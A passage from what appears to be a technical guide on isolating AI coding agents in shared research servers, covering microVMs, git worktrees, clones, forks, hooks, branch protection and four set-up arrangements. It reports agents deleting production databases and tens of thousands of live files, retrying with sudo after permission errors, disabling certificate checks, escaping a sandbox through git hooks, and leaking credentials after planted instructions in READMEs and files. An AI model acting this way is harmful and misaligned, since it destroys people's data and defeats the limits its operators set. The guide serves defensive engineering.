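*Sandboxing coding agents* (Lee, 2026) describes a stricter set-up in which two agents work on one project, each in its own microVM with its own copy of the repository and no shared skills. Lee gives each sandbox a GitHub token that works only for that repository and expires, and loads a separate SSH agent with a key that can sign changes but not log in. Lee warns that saving one GitHub credential for all sandboxes, as Docker's instructions suggest, would give every agent access to the whole account. In a trial, an agent made a small change, signed it and opened a pull request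 in 30 seconds without asking for permission.

### The database deleted at PocketOS

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the founder, Jer Crane, had the coding program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, doing routine work in a test environment. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem. It found an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the production database. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

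When asked about it later, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. A model's explanation of its own earlier action isn't very good evidence of the cause, but this one is consistent with an honest mistake, which is one of the reasons Anthropic lists for harmful actions.

PocketOS had a separate test environment, but it didn't protect production because the token covered both. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to one environment. This token covered the whole account. Railway acknowledges in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) that its website didn't make clear which kind to choose, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the job required.

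A virtual machine would have helped if it had kept the agent away from the file with the token. If the token had been inside the virtual machine, the agent could have sent the same request however strong the isolation was, and the activity would have looked normal at the kernel and hypervisor level. A token limited to the test environment should have prevented the loss even on Crane's own machine.

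Railway recovered the data. Customers already had 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but deletions requested directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour period to those requests and said the incident had prompted the change. It also delayed the deletion of backups, which had disappeared from the customer's view along with the volume. It still keeps separate backups at another site in case of disaster.

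The undo period protects well against mistakes because it doesn't depend on the agent, the token or anybody reading a prompt. But it helps only if somebody notices the mistake within two days, and it doesn't stop an agent from reading or copying the data.

### One Terraform setup for two websites

Separate projects need separate administration as well as separate machines. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Alexey Grigorev posted as alexeyondata in March 2026, describes how work on a new website destroyed the systems behind an older one. The older site held two and a half years of homework and projects from his online courses.

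Both used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file* that lists the resources it manages. Grigorev added the new site to the existing setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude Code had advised him to keep the two separate.

On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev started the deployment from a new computer, but the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating everything again. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old Terraform files and pointed the agent to them. The agent unpacked them, which replaced the current state file with the one that listed the live course site. It then decided that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev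 thought this sounded logical and let it run.

The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains why Terraform had the wrong information, but the damage reached the course site because the two projects shared a setup. If the new site had had its own state file and cloud account, the same command would have deleted only an unfinished website.

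Amazon found a database copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The faster support he bought that night added about 10% to his cloud bill. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, restores one every night to test it, and has turned on deletion protection. He also runs all Terraform commands himself and is considering separate cloud accounts for development and production.

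### Memory and graphics processors

Separation would have cost Grigorev a few dollars a month. On a laboratory's own server, it mainly requires more memory. *TideSand* (2026) measured agents that used the processor in short bursts but kept their memory occupied in between. Several virtual machines can take turns on one processor, but the others can't use memory that an idle machine still holds unless the host can reclaim it.

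Ten virtual machines sized for the memory peak of the most extreme task that Zheng, Yang and colleagues measured would reserve about 40 GB but use about 2.6 GB on average. Containers share free memory more easily because they all use the host's kernel. *TideSand* describes several newer systems that reduce the waste, including one that compresses an agent's memory while the model is generating a response. Most laboratories don't have these systems, so they would have to size the machines by hand or stop idle ones.

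Separate machines also use more disk space. Docker sandboxes don't share container image layers, so ten agents may keep ten copies of the same software. The contributor to Docker's blog calls this wasteful but worth it.

Graphics processors are harder to divide. If a server has four GPUs and gives one to each of four teams' virtual machines, a GPU sits idle whenever its team is asleep, and no team can use two at once. Some GPUs can be split into smaller parts, but that doesn't help a job that needs a whole GPU. Firecracker may not work for GPU jobs. AWS said in an early description that Firecracker didn't support accelerators and couldn't pass hardware through to a virtual machine.

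A better arrangement is to run the agent in a small machine without a GPU and have it submit heavy computations to a shared scheduler, so the GPUs stay available to everyone. However, the job runs on a shared compute node under the account that submitted it. If that is Ana's account, the job can delete her files there, even though the agent runs in a virtual machine. The job should run as `ana-ai`, and the compute nodes still need current kernels.

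### Large datasets and work in common

Copying data into every instance quickly becomes impractical. A dataset of 10 TB takes more than two hours to copy over a 10-gigabit connection at full speed, and ten agents with their own copies would need 100 TB. Most analyses only read the original data, so the instances can share one read-only copy and write their results elsewhere. For a container, Ana could start the agent like this:

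```
docker run --rm -it \
    --mount type=bind,src=/data/assay,dst=/data,readonly \
    assay-agent
```

Here `assay-agent` is a container image with the agent and its tools. The agent can read the dataset at `/data` but can't change it. Read-only access protects the data from deletion but not from disclosure, and it doesn't reduce the load on the file server.

Separate instances also make joint work slower. On a shared server, Ana can open a colleague's half-finished plot as soon as he tells her where it is. If the file is on his own virtual machine, he has to send it or put it in a common directory. People who exchange files all day should therefore share an instance, even if each has an agent. A separate machine for every agent makes more sense when the agents run unfamiliar code, need conflicting versions of the same software, or read a lot of text from strangers.

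Setting up the instances takes time as well, which may explain why many people don't use them. Prasakis surveyed 80 people. Of the 68 who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in any kind of sandbox. Common complaints were awkward file sharing and having to set up tools and logins again. He recruited respondents mainly from his own network and university, and treats the answers as anecdotal.

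Each full virtual machine also has its own operating system to update, so a laboratory with ten hand-installed machines has ten kernels to patch after another vulnerability like Copy Fail. It can avoid most of this work by keeping one standard image with the usual software, updating that image, and replacing the old instances with new ones made from it. Replacing them is easy if the data and finished work are stored elsewhere, but much harder if each machine holds months of files that exist nowhere else.

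## A separate copy of the repository for each agent

Each agent can have its own copy of the repository on a machine it shares with people and other agents. This takes less memory and upkeep than giving every agent a separate machine, and people don't have to pass files back and forth between machines. People and agents exchange changes through git, which most software projects use to record versions. Separate copies prevent a common accident, in which two people or agents edit the same file and one overwrites the other's work. They do little to prevent problems outside the repository.

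### Commits, branches and remotes

A project under git is an ordinary directory with a subdirectory called `.git` at the top. According to Git's documentation, `.git` contains a compressed database of the project's whole history, named pointers into that history, and a file called the index. A *commit* is one step in the history. It records the tracked files as they were at that moment and points to the commit before it. A *branch* is a named pointer to the latest commit in one line of work, and `HEAD` records which branch a working directory is on. The *index* holds what will go into the next commit.

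A *remote* is another copy of the repository, usually on a server. `git push` sends commits to it and `git fetch` gets commits from it. Commits don't move between copies until somebody runs one of these commands.

Git tracks only the files that somebody has added to it. Projects usually tell it to ignore passwords, large datasets and results.

### Worktrees, clones and forks

Suppose Ana has a copy of the `assay` repository in `~/assay`. She wants one agent to repair the import script and another to redraw the plots, both under her own account, while she carries on with her own work. She can create two worktrees, which are extra working directories attached to her existing repository:

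```
cd ~/assay
git worktree add -b import ../assay-import main
git worktree add -b plots ../assay-plots main
```

Each `add` command creates a directory and a new branch that starts from the project's `main` branch. Ana then starts one agent in each directory. Every worktree has its own files, `HEAD` and index, so both agents can edit the same script without changing each other's version. Git also won't open the same branch in two worktrees unless someone forces it to.

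The worktrees share nearly everything else. The `.git` in a new worktree is a text file that points to `~/assay/.git`, where Git finds the history, branches, settings and hooks (scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as before a commit). If the import agent runs `git config user.name "import agent"`, Ana's next commit from `~/assay` will carry that name. `git stash` sets unfinished edits aside, but all the worktrees share one list of stashes, so one agent can apply the other's edits by mistake. An agent that deletes `~/assay/.git` destroys the local history of all three directories.

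Agent programs also create worktrees themselves, which can be confusing. In March 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor reported a case in *Agent modifies git internal files outside workspace, corrupting worktree references*. He had opened a worktree and asked the agent to edit some source files. The agent made the edits in a different worktree, which Cursor had created in his user directory, so he was compiling and running files that hadn't changed. One of the repository's internal files also now pointed to the wrong directory, and he had to repair it by hand. Cursor replied that the first problem was a known issue and the second was a side effect of creating one worktree from inside another.

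A clone is more independent. Ana could give each agent one from the laboratory's git server:

```
git clone git@git.example.org:lab/assay.git ~/assay-import
git clone git@git.example.org:lab/assay.git ~/assay-plots
```

Each clone has its own history, branches and settings, and git doesn't copy the original's settings or hooks into it. If an agent ruins its clone, Ana can delete the directory and make another.

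When a clone is on the same disk as the original repository, Git normally saves space by giving it hard links to the original's history files, so each file has two names. Deleting one name leaves the other intact, but a disk error in the file damages both repositories. The option `--no-hardlinks` makes real copies. The option `--shared` makes the clone read its history from the original instead of storing it. If Git later deletes commits that the original no longer needs, the clone can become corrupt.

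A fork is a copy on the hosting service that belongs to a different account there. Suppose the agents have an account called `ana-agent`, which can write to its own fork but not to the laboratory's repository:

```
git clone git@git.example.org:ana-agent/assay.git ~/assay-import
cd ~/assay-import
git remote add upstream git@git.example.org:lab/assay.git
```

Ana repeats this in `~/assay-plots` for the second agent. Each agent gets other people's changes from `upstream` and pushes its own to the fork. An agent's changes reach the laboratory's repository only through a pull request, which somebody with write access has to accept.

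A mirror can serve a similar purpose without a second account on the hosting service. An administrator runs `git clone --mirror` to make a complete copy of the repository. The agents clone from that copy, so they need no credentials for the main server. But they shouldn't push to the mirror, because each update from the main server overwrites the mirror's branches. They need somewhere else to leave their branches for a person to collect.

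| | Worktree | Clone | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working files and index | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Local branches and history | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Settings and hooks | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| If an agent deletes `~/assay/.git` | Its own worktree loses its history too | Its clone still works | Its clone still works |
| Who can change the laboratory's `main` | Anyone whose credentials allow a push | Anyone whose credentials allow a push | Only someone who accepts a pull request |
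| Extra effort | One command | One command and more disk space | An account and a credential for the agent |

### One change from edit to merge

The import script fails on files from a German instrument that writes 3,7 instead of 3.7. The import agent edits `import.py` in its own directory and runs the tests. At this point only its working file has changed. Then it records the change and sends it to the server:

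```
git add import.py
git commit -m "Accept decimal commas in measurements"
git push origin import
```

The first command puts the new version of the file in the index, the second commits the index to the branch `import`, and the third sends that branch to the server. None of them changes `main`, Ana's files or the other agent's files.

The agent opens a pull request. Ben reads the diff, notices that the script now also reads "1,200" as 1.2, and leaves a comment. The agent adds a second commit that applies the new rule only to files from that instrument, and Ben approves. The server then merges the branch, which usually creates a commit with two parents, the previous end of `main` and the end of `import`. Ana gets the change when she next runs `git pull`.

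If the plots agent has changed the same lines, git reports a conflict when it tries to merge the second branch, and somebody has to choose between the versions. If both agents saved to one file instead, one might silently overwrite the other's changes. But git only compares lines and doesn't check whether the merged code works. Suppose the import agent renames a function, and the plots agent adds a call to the old name in another file. Git merges the two branches without reporting a conflict, and the plots stop working. To catch this, a team can require each branch to include the latest `main` and pass its tests again before the merge.

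Committed changes are easy to undo. Ana can delete the branch before the merge, or use `git revert` afterwards, which adds a commit that reverses the change and keeps both in the history. Neither method recovers work that was never committed. `git worktree remove` won't delete a worktree that has uncommitted changes or new files unless somebody adds `--force`. But the check skips ignored files, so if an agent has written three days of results to an ignored directory, the command deletes them along with the worktree.

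### What two agents still share

Ana's two agents still run under her account, on one machine, with her keys. A worktree or clone is a directory, and git doesn't confine a program to it. The import agent can open `~/assay-plots` as easily as its own files.

Agents can also interfere with each other without opening the wrong file. If the project's tests start a web server on port 8000, a second agent's server fails to start while the first is running. If the second agent's tests continue anyway, they connect to the first agent's server and test that agent's code instead. Two test runs that empty and refill the same database will produce failures that neither agent can explain from its own changes. Scripts that write to a fixed path such as `/tmp/assay-cache` mix up the agents' intermediate results, and an agent that stops "the old server" may stop one that another agent is using.

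Ana can fix most of this with a port, a test database and a temporary directory for each agent, which she can set when she starts it:

```
mkdir -p ~/tmp/import
PORT=8001 DATABASE=assay_import TMPDIR=~/tmp/import claude
```

The project's scripts have to read these variables, and many don't. Adapting them is often most of the work of running agents in parallel, since creating the worktree takes only one command.

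A new worktree or clone contains only what git tracks, so it lacks ignored files that the tests need, such as the dataset and the file of passwords. People copy these in or, when they're large, link to the originals. A link gives the agent a path from its own copy of the project to the live files.

### The 48,218 files deleted in September 2026

A developer lost most of a project through links of this kind, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. He had asked Claude Code to repair programs for analysing historical stock-options data. Claude Code was supposed to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last had to rebuild a test copy of the project, which he called a mirror (not a git mirror).

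The old test copy contained 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live working files. When the agent cleared out the old copy, it followed the junctions and deleted live files too. In just over 100 seconds it removed about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 were live.

The deletion also reached the live project's `.git` directory. The index survived, so git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents and the history were gone. Commenters on Reddit criticised the developer for having no copy on a remote server. His Reddit post is the only source for this account and has since disappeared, so details such as the exact cleanup command are unknown.

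The instruction to work on copies was sensible, and the agent seems to have believed it was following that instruction, but the copies weren't independent. A fresh clone from a server wouldn't have contained the junctions, although somebody might have added them later to avoid duplicating the data. A separate account with read-only access to the live files would have blocked the deletion even with the junctions in place.

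Linux has similar traps. `rm -r` normally deletes a symbolic link and leaves its target alone, but `rm -r data/*` deletes the real files if `data` is a link to a directory. Ana can list the links in a copy before anyone clears it out:

```
find ~/assay-import -type l -exec ls -l {} +
```

A remote copy would have saved the history up to the last push, whatever the agent did on the developer's machine. Guillemot recovered many of his files from GitHub this way after losing his home directory. A remote copy wouldn't have saved ignored files or recent uncommitted work, so data needs a backup outside git. History on the same disk, within reach of the same account, is useful for undoing edits but a poor backup.

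### Settings that run programs

A repository that several people or agents can write to also gives little protection if an agent follows hostile instructions, because git's settings and hooks can start programs. A setting may name the editor that git opens for commit messages or a helper that supplies a password. Git runs these programs under the account of whoever is using git, so anyone who can write to the settings or hooks can run code as the next person who uses git there.

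Suppose an agent running as `ana-ai` has write access to the repository in `/srv/assay`. It follows a stranger's instruction in a README and changes a git setting. The next time Ana uses git in that directory, a program the stranger chose may run with access to her keys. Closing her home directory to other accounts doesn't protect them, because the program runs as Ana. She may not have to type a git command, since many code editors, and shell prompts that show the current branch, run git automatically.

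Git's developers have known about this problem since at least 2017, when a message titled *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks* described a repository in a shared network directory. Unless the administrator is very careful, the people who can write to its settings may include someone the most privileged user wouldn't want running commands on their behalf. The problem also affects coding agents. *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (CVE Program, 2026) records that an agent under an attacker's influence could write git settings that later ran outside its sandbox. Blake (2026), in *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, reports a flaw that affected many agent programs through their routine git checks at startup.

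Cloning blocks this path because a clone doesn't inherit settings or hooks. For that reason, according to Git's documentation, it is generally safe to clone an untrusted repository and inspect its history. Running git inside somebody else's `.git` directory is not safe, and worktrees of one repository carry the same risk because they all use one set of settings. Worktrees suit several agents that already run under one account, where there is no barrier to lose, but are much less suitable for a person and an agent with separate accounts.

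### The ownership check

Until April 2022, people could be exposed to another user's git settings without knowingly using a shared repository. When git is run in a directory that isn't a repository, it searches the directories above for one. On a machine with a common scratch disk, another user could create a repository near the top of the disk, and git would apply its settings to everyone who worked below. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) urged users of multi-user machines to upgrade to version 2.35.2, which fixed this.

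Since then, git has refused by default to work in a repository that belongs to another account. A person can list exceptions under a setting called `safe.directory`:

```
git config --global --add safe.directory /srv/assay
```

Git accepts these exceptions only from settings outside the repository, such as the person's own or the machine's, so a repository's own settings can't mark it as safe. The value `*` turns the check off for every repository. Szczepanik, in *Security considerations for accessing shared datasets on multi-user machines*, calls adding an exception "essentially a declaration of trust" and advises research groups against using the asterisk. Since Git 2.46, people with many shared repositories can instead trust everything under one directory, such as `/data/projects/*`.

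An agent that runs into git's refusal is quite likely to add the exception itself, because the error message prints the command for doing so. The agent can end up treating a check meant for a person as one more error to fix.

The check also looks at who owns a repository, not who can write to it. In `/srv/assay`, which belongs to Ana, git warns the agent but not her. If the group `assay` can write to the directory, `ana-ai` can change the repository's settings, and Ana's git will still use them because she owns the repository. The risk is greater when Ana runs git through sudo, because git then accepts her repositories as well as root's, and a program named in the settings could run as root. She shouldn't use sudo with git in any repository her agent can change.

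Stolee, a git contributor, acknowledged in *What is Git's Security Boundary?* (2022), written two weeks after the fix, that the fix didn't protect people who share a repository on purpose. Somebody who takes over one person's account can change the repository's settings and spread to the others' accounts. He asked whether making an exception for a repository means trusting everyone with access to it forever, or only needing to use it. He suggested that git run only programs chosen by the user or the machine's administrator. But this would have ended the hooks directory, and he worried that git's commitment to supporting older set-ups might rule it out. The current documentation still describes hooks in the repository.

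Ana can avoid the problem by letting the agent keep its own clone in `/home/ana-ai/assay` and collecting its work over SSH:

```
cd ~/assay
git fetch ssh://ana-ai@localhost/home/ana-ai/assay import
git diff main...FETCH_HEAD
```

The part of git that reads the agent's repository then runs as `ana-ai`, so any program named in the agent's settings runs with only the agent's access. Ana receives commits and can read them before merging.

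None of this makes the code safe to run. Stolee says git isn't responsible for people's habit of cloning a project and immediately building it, because git has only delivered the files they requested.

### Rules on the server

An agent with its own clone can still push to the laboratory's `main` if its credentials allow it. It can also *force* a push, which replaces a branch's history on the server with the agent's version and can drop other people's commits. Firm rules have to be enforced on the server, because hooks in the agent's clone won't reliably prevent such pushes. The agent can edit those hooks, and according to Git's documentation, the `--no-verify` option skips the check before a commit.

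GitHub calls these branch protection rules. By default, a rule blocks forced pushes to the branches it covers and blocks their deletion, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. It can also require a pull request for every change. Anthropic's incident log describes an agent that deleted branches from a server while "cleaning up". A rule like this would have stopped it from deleting the protected branches, but not a colleague's unprotected one.

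The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* set a stricter standard for its own projects. They require a pull request, at least one approval and passing tests, and nobody can bypass the pull request. New commits cancel earlier approvals. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a small fix, push another commit to the same branch, and have that commit merged without review. The agency also recommends signed commits, which are useful when agents and people share a project because anyone can change the author's name on an ordinary commit in their settings.

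A laboratory with a plain git server and no hosting service can get the two most basic protections with two commands:

```
git -C /srv/git/assay.git config receive.denyNonFastForwards true
git -C /srv/git/assay.git config receive.denyDeletes true
```

Git's `receive.denyNonFastForwards` setting blocks pushes that would drop existing commits, and `receive.denyDeletes` blocks pushes that would delete branches or tags. Hooks on the server can also restrict which people may change which branches. The settings and hooks both fail if the agent can edit the files in `/srv/git/assay.git` directly, so the repository should be on another machine, or the agent should reach it through an account that allows git commands but no shell.

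The agent's credential needs limits too. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that each fine-grained access token works for a single owner's resources. Its creator can restrict it to particular repositories and permissions, and an organisation can require approval for any such token that reaches its repositories. The import agent would need only a token for `assay` with permission to write code and open pull requests. If the token leaked or the agent misused it, the laboratory's other repositories would be out of reach.

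Limiting the token's permissions can't replace the branch rule, because on GitHub the permission to push code also covers merging a pull request. The token shouldn't include administrator rights, or the agent could remove the rule.

Required review also works only if the agent doesn't have a reviewer's credentials. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but if an agent opens one as `ana-agent` and can also use Ana's login on the same machine, it can approve its own work in her name. An agent that looks for other credentials after an error might do this when it sees "review required". This is a good reason to run the agent under its own account on the machine as well as on GitHub.

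Two agents can produce changes faster than Ana and Ben can review them. Small pull requests help, and so does limiting review to the branches people depend on. If the agents' own branches have no rules, the agents can commit and push as often as needed, which also keeps the backup current.

### Whether this is enough for trusted colleagues

Even colleagues who trust each other may need more than separate clones and a protected `main`. This may be true of Ana and Ben, even though Ana has no reason to think that Ben would read her drafts or sabotage her code, and pull requests already keep their work apart.

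Giving each agent its own copy of the repository is mostly the right approach for the code. If Ana and Ben each work in a clone and push regularly, neither agent can silently overwrite the other person's edits. An agent that wrecks a clone destroys at most the work since the last push. The group can undo a bad merge in a minute. The group also doesn't have to maintain virtual machines, and everyone can still open a file that a colleague mentions.

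The argument fails when both clones are under one shared account, because Ana's agent can then delete Ben's clone, however independent its history is. Trust between Ana and Ben doesn't prevent this, since an agent can endanger even the files of the person it works for, as Guillemot's agent did when it tested its cleanup on Guillemot's home directory. Separate accounts are therefore part of the minimum, even among close friends.

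Separate clones also don't protect running jobs or the files a group keeps outside git. In many laboratories those files include the measurements, which are often harder to replace than the code. Somebody should therefore keep a backup that no agent's account can access.

Even if Ben means well, his agent also reads packages and web pages written by strangers. If he and Ana share one repository directory, a malicious instruction in that text can reach her account through git's settings. With separate clones, the instruction can reach her only as a change to the code, which a reviewer might notice.

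Separate repositories are a reasonable main arrangement for a small group that writes code together, gives its agents separate accounts without sudo, pushes to a protected server and keeps its data read-only or backed up. They're also enough for one person running several agents on a project that could be redone in an afternoon. If a group handles confidential data or lets agents install whatever they find, reviewing merges into `main` isn't enough, because an agent can read the data or run a package long before anyone opens the pull request.

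## One research group's server under four arrangements

In this invented example, Ana, Ben, Carla and Daniel share one server with four GPUs. Ana, Ben and Carla each have an agent. Daniel doesn't want one, and he looks after the machine.

Their measurements fill 40 TB in `/data/assay`, which is too much to copy for every agent. All four people add new files each week, so their accounts can write there. The project's scripts keep an index at `/srv/cache/index.db`, and every account working on the project can write to that directory. Home directories are closed to other accounts. Every night a second machine fetches a backup that nobody on the server can change.

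The group is considering four arrangements:

- A: Each agent runs under its person's account, which has full sudo without a password.
- B: Each agent runs under its person's account, without sudo, in its own worktree of that person's repository.
- C: Each agent has its own account and its own clone, without sudo. It can read the measurements but can't change them.
- D: Each agent has its own virtual machine and is root inside it. The host shares the measurements with it read-only.

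In B and C, Daniel installs software from a separate administrator account.

### Five events

1. Ana's agent wants to empty an output directory and runs `rm -rf $OUT/*`. Nothing has set `OUT`, so the shell reads the path as `/*`, meaning everything at the top of the disk. In A, the agent uses sudo because some of the old output belongs to root.
2. Ana has started two training runs and asks her agent to stop the older one. The agent runs `pkill -f train.py`. Ben has a run with the same script name, now in its third day.
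3. The project won't build without a system library for HDF5 files.
4. Ana's agent downloads a tool whose README tells agents to send any credentials they find to a web address, and the agent obeys.
5. Ana's and Ben's agents both start a test server on port 8000 and both rebuild `index.db`.

The first two resemble things agents did on Harvard's cluster in July 2026. Zheng and colleagues found that the variable was unset in 3.5% of `rm -rf $VAR/` commands. Many of those probably did no damage, because GNU's `rm` refuses to delete `/` itself, but it doesn't refuse `rm -rf $VAR/*`. The logs also contain 5,612 commands by agents to kill processes and 24 by people. The real gap is likely smaller, since a person's `kill` usually runs inside the shell and wouldn't appear in a list of processes.

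The fourth event is much less likely on any one attempt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* puts the success rate of such attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 at about 0.1% on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses. The example assumes that the attack works, to show what damage it would do.

| Event | A: person's account, full sudo | B: person's account, worktree | C: own account, clone | D: own virtual machine |
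|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deletion | Everyone loses everything on the server. Reinstall it and restore the backup. | Ana loses her home directory, and the group loses the measurements and index. Restore them. | The agent loses its files, and the group loses the index. Clone again and rebuild the index. | The agent loses its machine. Create a new one. |
| Stopping one job | Ana's and Ben's runs all stop. Restart from the last checkpoints. | Both of Ana's runs stop. Restart the newer one. | Nothing stops. Ana stops the run herself. | Ana's runs continue, but the agent may stop its own. |
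| Missing library | The agent installs it at once, perhaps breaking Ben's analysis. Reverse the change. | The agent waits for Daniel or finds a workaround in Ana's account. | The agent waits for Daniel or finds a workaround in its own account. | The agent installs it at once. Nobody else is affected. |
| Planted instruction | Everyone's stored keys may leak. Replace them all. | Ana's keys may leak. Replace them. | The agent's keys may leak. Replace them. |
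| Same port and file | One agent may kill the other's server, and the index may be damaged. Restart and rebuild. | One server fails to start, and the index may be damaged. Change the port and rebuild. | As in B. | No clash. |
| Do the machine's logs separate agent from person? | No | No | Yes, if auditing is on | Yes, if the logs leave the virtual machine |

### Deletions and backups

Under B, the measurements are still lost even though nobody's everyday account has sudo, because Ana's account can write to `/data/assay` and so can her agent. The shell expands `/*` in alphabetical order, so `rm` reaches `/data` before `/home`. Copying 40 TB back over a 10-gigabit connection takes about nine hours at full speed.

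The group can fix this without switching arrangements. A single dedicated account could add new measurements, while everyone's everyday account could only read them. This takes perhaps half an hour to set up and gives more benefit for the effort than anything else in the comparison.

In D, the host has to enforce the read-only restriction, because root inside the virtual machine could undo one set there. virtiofsd, a program that serves a host directory to a virtual machine, has a `--readonly` option that does this. In libvirt, a common tool for managing virtual machines on Linux, the share would look like this:

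```
<filesystem type='mount' accessmode='passthrough'>
  <driver type='virtiofs'/>
  <source dir='/data/assay'/>
  <target dir='assay'/>
  <readonly/>
</filesystem>
```

The `readonly` line works with this kind of share from libvirt 11.0.0, according to libvirt's *[PATCH] virtiofs*.

The table's remedy in D is a new machine. libvirt's *Sharing files with Virtiofs* advises against reverting a machine with shared directories to a snapshot, even if it seems quicker, because the snapshot doesn't include the shared files. If Ana's agent also writes its results to a shared directory, restoring Monday's snapshot would leave Wednesday's results in place.

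All of these remedies depend on the second machine fetching the backups. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running agents, recommends keeping the means of recovery out of reach of any single failure. In A, the same deletion would erase both the originals and any backups on a disk attached to the server.

### Stopping the wrong job

In A, the agent's first `pkill` stops both of Ana's runs but gets an error for Ben's, which belongs to another account. If the agent tries to get around the error by repeating the command with sudo, it stops Ben's run too. Zheng and colleagues saw agents on the Harvard cluster retry with sudo after permission errors.

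B protects Ben but not Ana's newer run. A broader command would do more harm. OpenAI reports that a model whose shell commands had all hung ran `kill -9 -1`, which targets every process the caller is allowed to kill, but the command timed out before it took effect. The same command would end everything Ana was running on the server in B, including the agent, but only what was running in the agent's virtual machine in D.

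Arrangement C blocks a reasonable request. The runs belong to `ana`, so `ana-ai` can't stop either of them, and Ana has to do it herself. But the agent can normally see both runs in the process list and tell her which is older.

D hides them altogether. The only `train.py` the agent can find is one it started itself, and if it doesn't ask first, it may end that one and report success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites one organisation's account of a year with internal agents, in which overly narrow permissions left agents making decisions from partial information. The account is only an anecdote, but it fits this case well. Ana should give her agent a job number or stop her jobs herself.

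### Missing software and leaked keys

An agent that can't install a library may try a workaround instead of waiting. At Harvard, agents that ran into a missing package or a failed security check sometimes switched off certificate verification or piped a downloaded script into a shell. In B, that script would run with access to Ana's keys, while in C it would run as `ana-ai`, so the risk differs between the two "waits or finds a workaround" cells.

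C and D carry the same risk from the planted instruction, because in both the agent needs some key to push its code. Both help by keeping Ana's own keys somewhere else. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, an employee was tricked into pasting a prompt that told Claude to send out the contents of a cloud credentials file, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. That instruction came from the user rather than a downloaded file, so the result is weak evidence about instructions in READMEs, but in C or D Ana's credentials file wouldn't have been there to send.

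In C, unlike D, other users can often read the command line of any running process, including a key that an agent has typed into it. Zheng and colleagues counted 127 exposed API keys in about three weeks. Daniel can configure Linux to hide other accounts' processes, and he should do this in B as well.

Blocking outgoing connections helps in every arrangement, but data can still leak through an approved address. Anthropic describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in which a planted file contained the attacker's own key for Anthropic's service. Claude uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account there, and the network filter allowed it because the service's address was on the approved list. Anthropic now rejects requests from Cowork's virtual machine unless they use the machine's own key.

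### Clashes that separate machines don't prevent

C prevents Ana's agent from killing Ben's test server, but both agents can still write to `index.db`. A separate port and index path for each agent would solve the problem, if the scripts allow it. In D, each machine has its own port 8000 and its own `/srv/cache`, so neither agent notices the other.

They can still clash over anything outside their machines. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started building a game together, 18 chose the same branch name, `mvp-game-loop`. If Ana's and Ben's agents push branches with the same name from separate clones, the Git server normally rejects the second push. If the second agent then force-pushes, it replaces the first agent's branch.

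In a harsher test, Anthropic gave three agents a virtual machine each and told them to rewrite the same program in three different languages. The program ran on a fourth machine, where all three agents had root. None knew about the others. They disabled each other's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes. Newer models often did better. Claude Mythos 5 ended 98% of its 120 runs in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic designed the conflict, so ordinary teams shouldn't expect conflict this severe. But if Ana and Ben give their agents root on a common test server, they have recreated arrangement A on that server, even if the agents run on separate machines.

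### What the logs can show

Under arrangements A and B, Daniel has to work out which processes came from agents as the Harvard researchers did, by tracing each process back to a known agent program. Under A, the wrong deletion also removes the server's own logs.

In D, the virtual machine appears on the host as a single process. Companies that tried Claude Cowork asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor what happened inside it, and Anthropic answered that the isolation worked in both directions. The agent's virtual machine therefore has to send its logs elsewhere as it runs.

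In any of the four arrangements, the upload that follows a planted instruction can look like an ordinary permitted request in the logs.

### Hours of work

The hours below are rough estimates. They assume that Daniel already knows Linux administration and that nothing goes badly wrong. Server updates take an hour a month. In B and C, the agents need eight packages a month, at about ten minutes each. In C, dealing with files that somebody can't open takes another hour a month.

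| | Set-up | Upkeep per month | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 1 hour | 13 hours |
| B | 2 hours | 2.5 hours | 32 hours |
| C | 6 hours | 3.5 hours | 48 hours |
| D | 24 hours | 6 hours | 96 hours |

Arrangement D takes six hours a month: one for the host, two for maintaining a standard image and replacing machines, one for moving files, and two for the GPUs. The GPUs also account for eight hours of the set-up time.

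The simplest way to give a virtual machine a GPU is *passthrough*, which assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, as described in Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata*. Three agents would take three of the four GPUs and leave one for four people. The alternative is to divide the GPUs, but NVIDIA's system for this needs a manager on the host, a driver in every virtual machine and a licensing system. Splitting a GPU into hardware partitions also requires root on the host, and nothing else may be using the GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Host MIG Provisioning*. Daniel would therefore have to wait for somebody's training run to finish.

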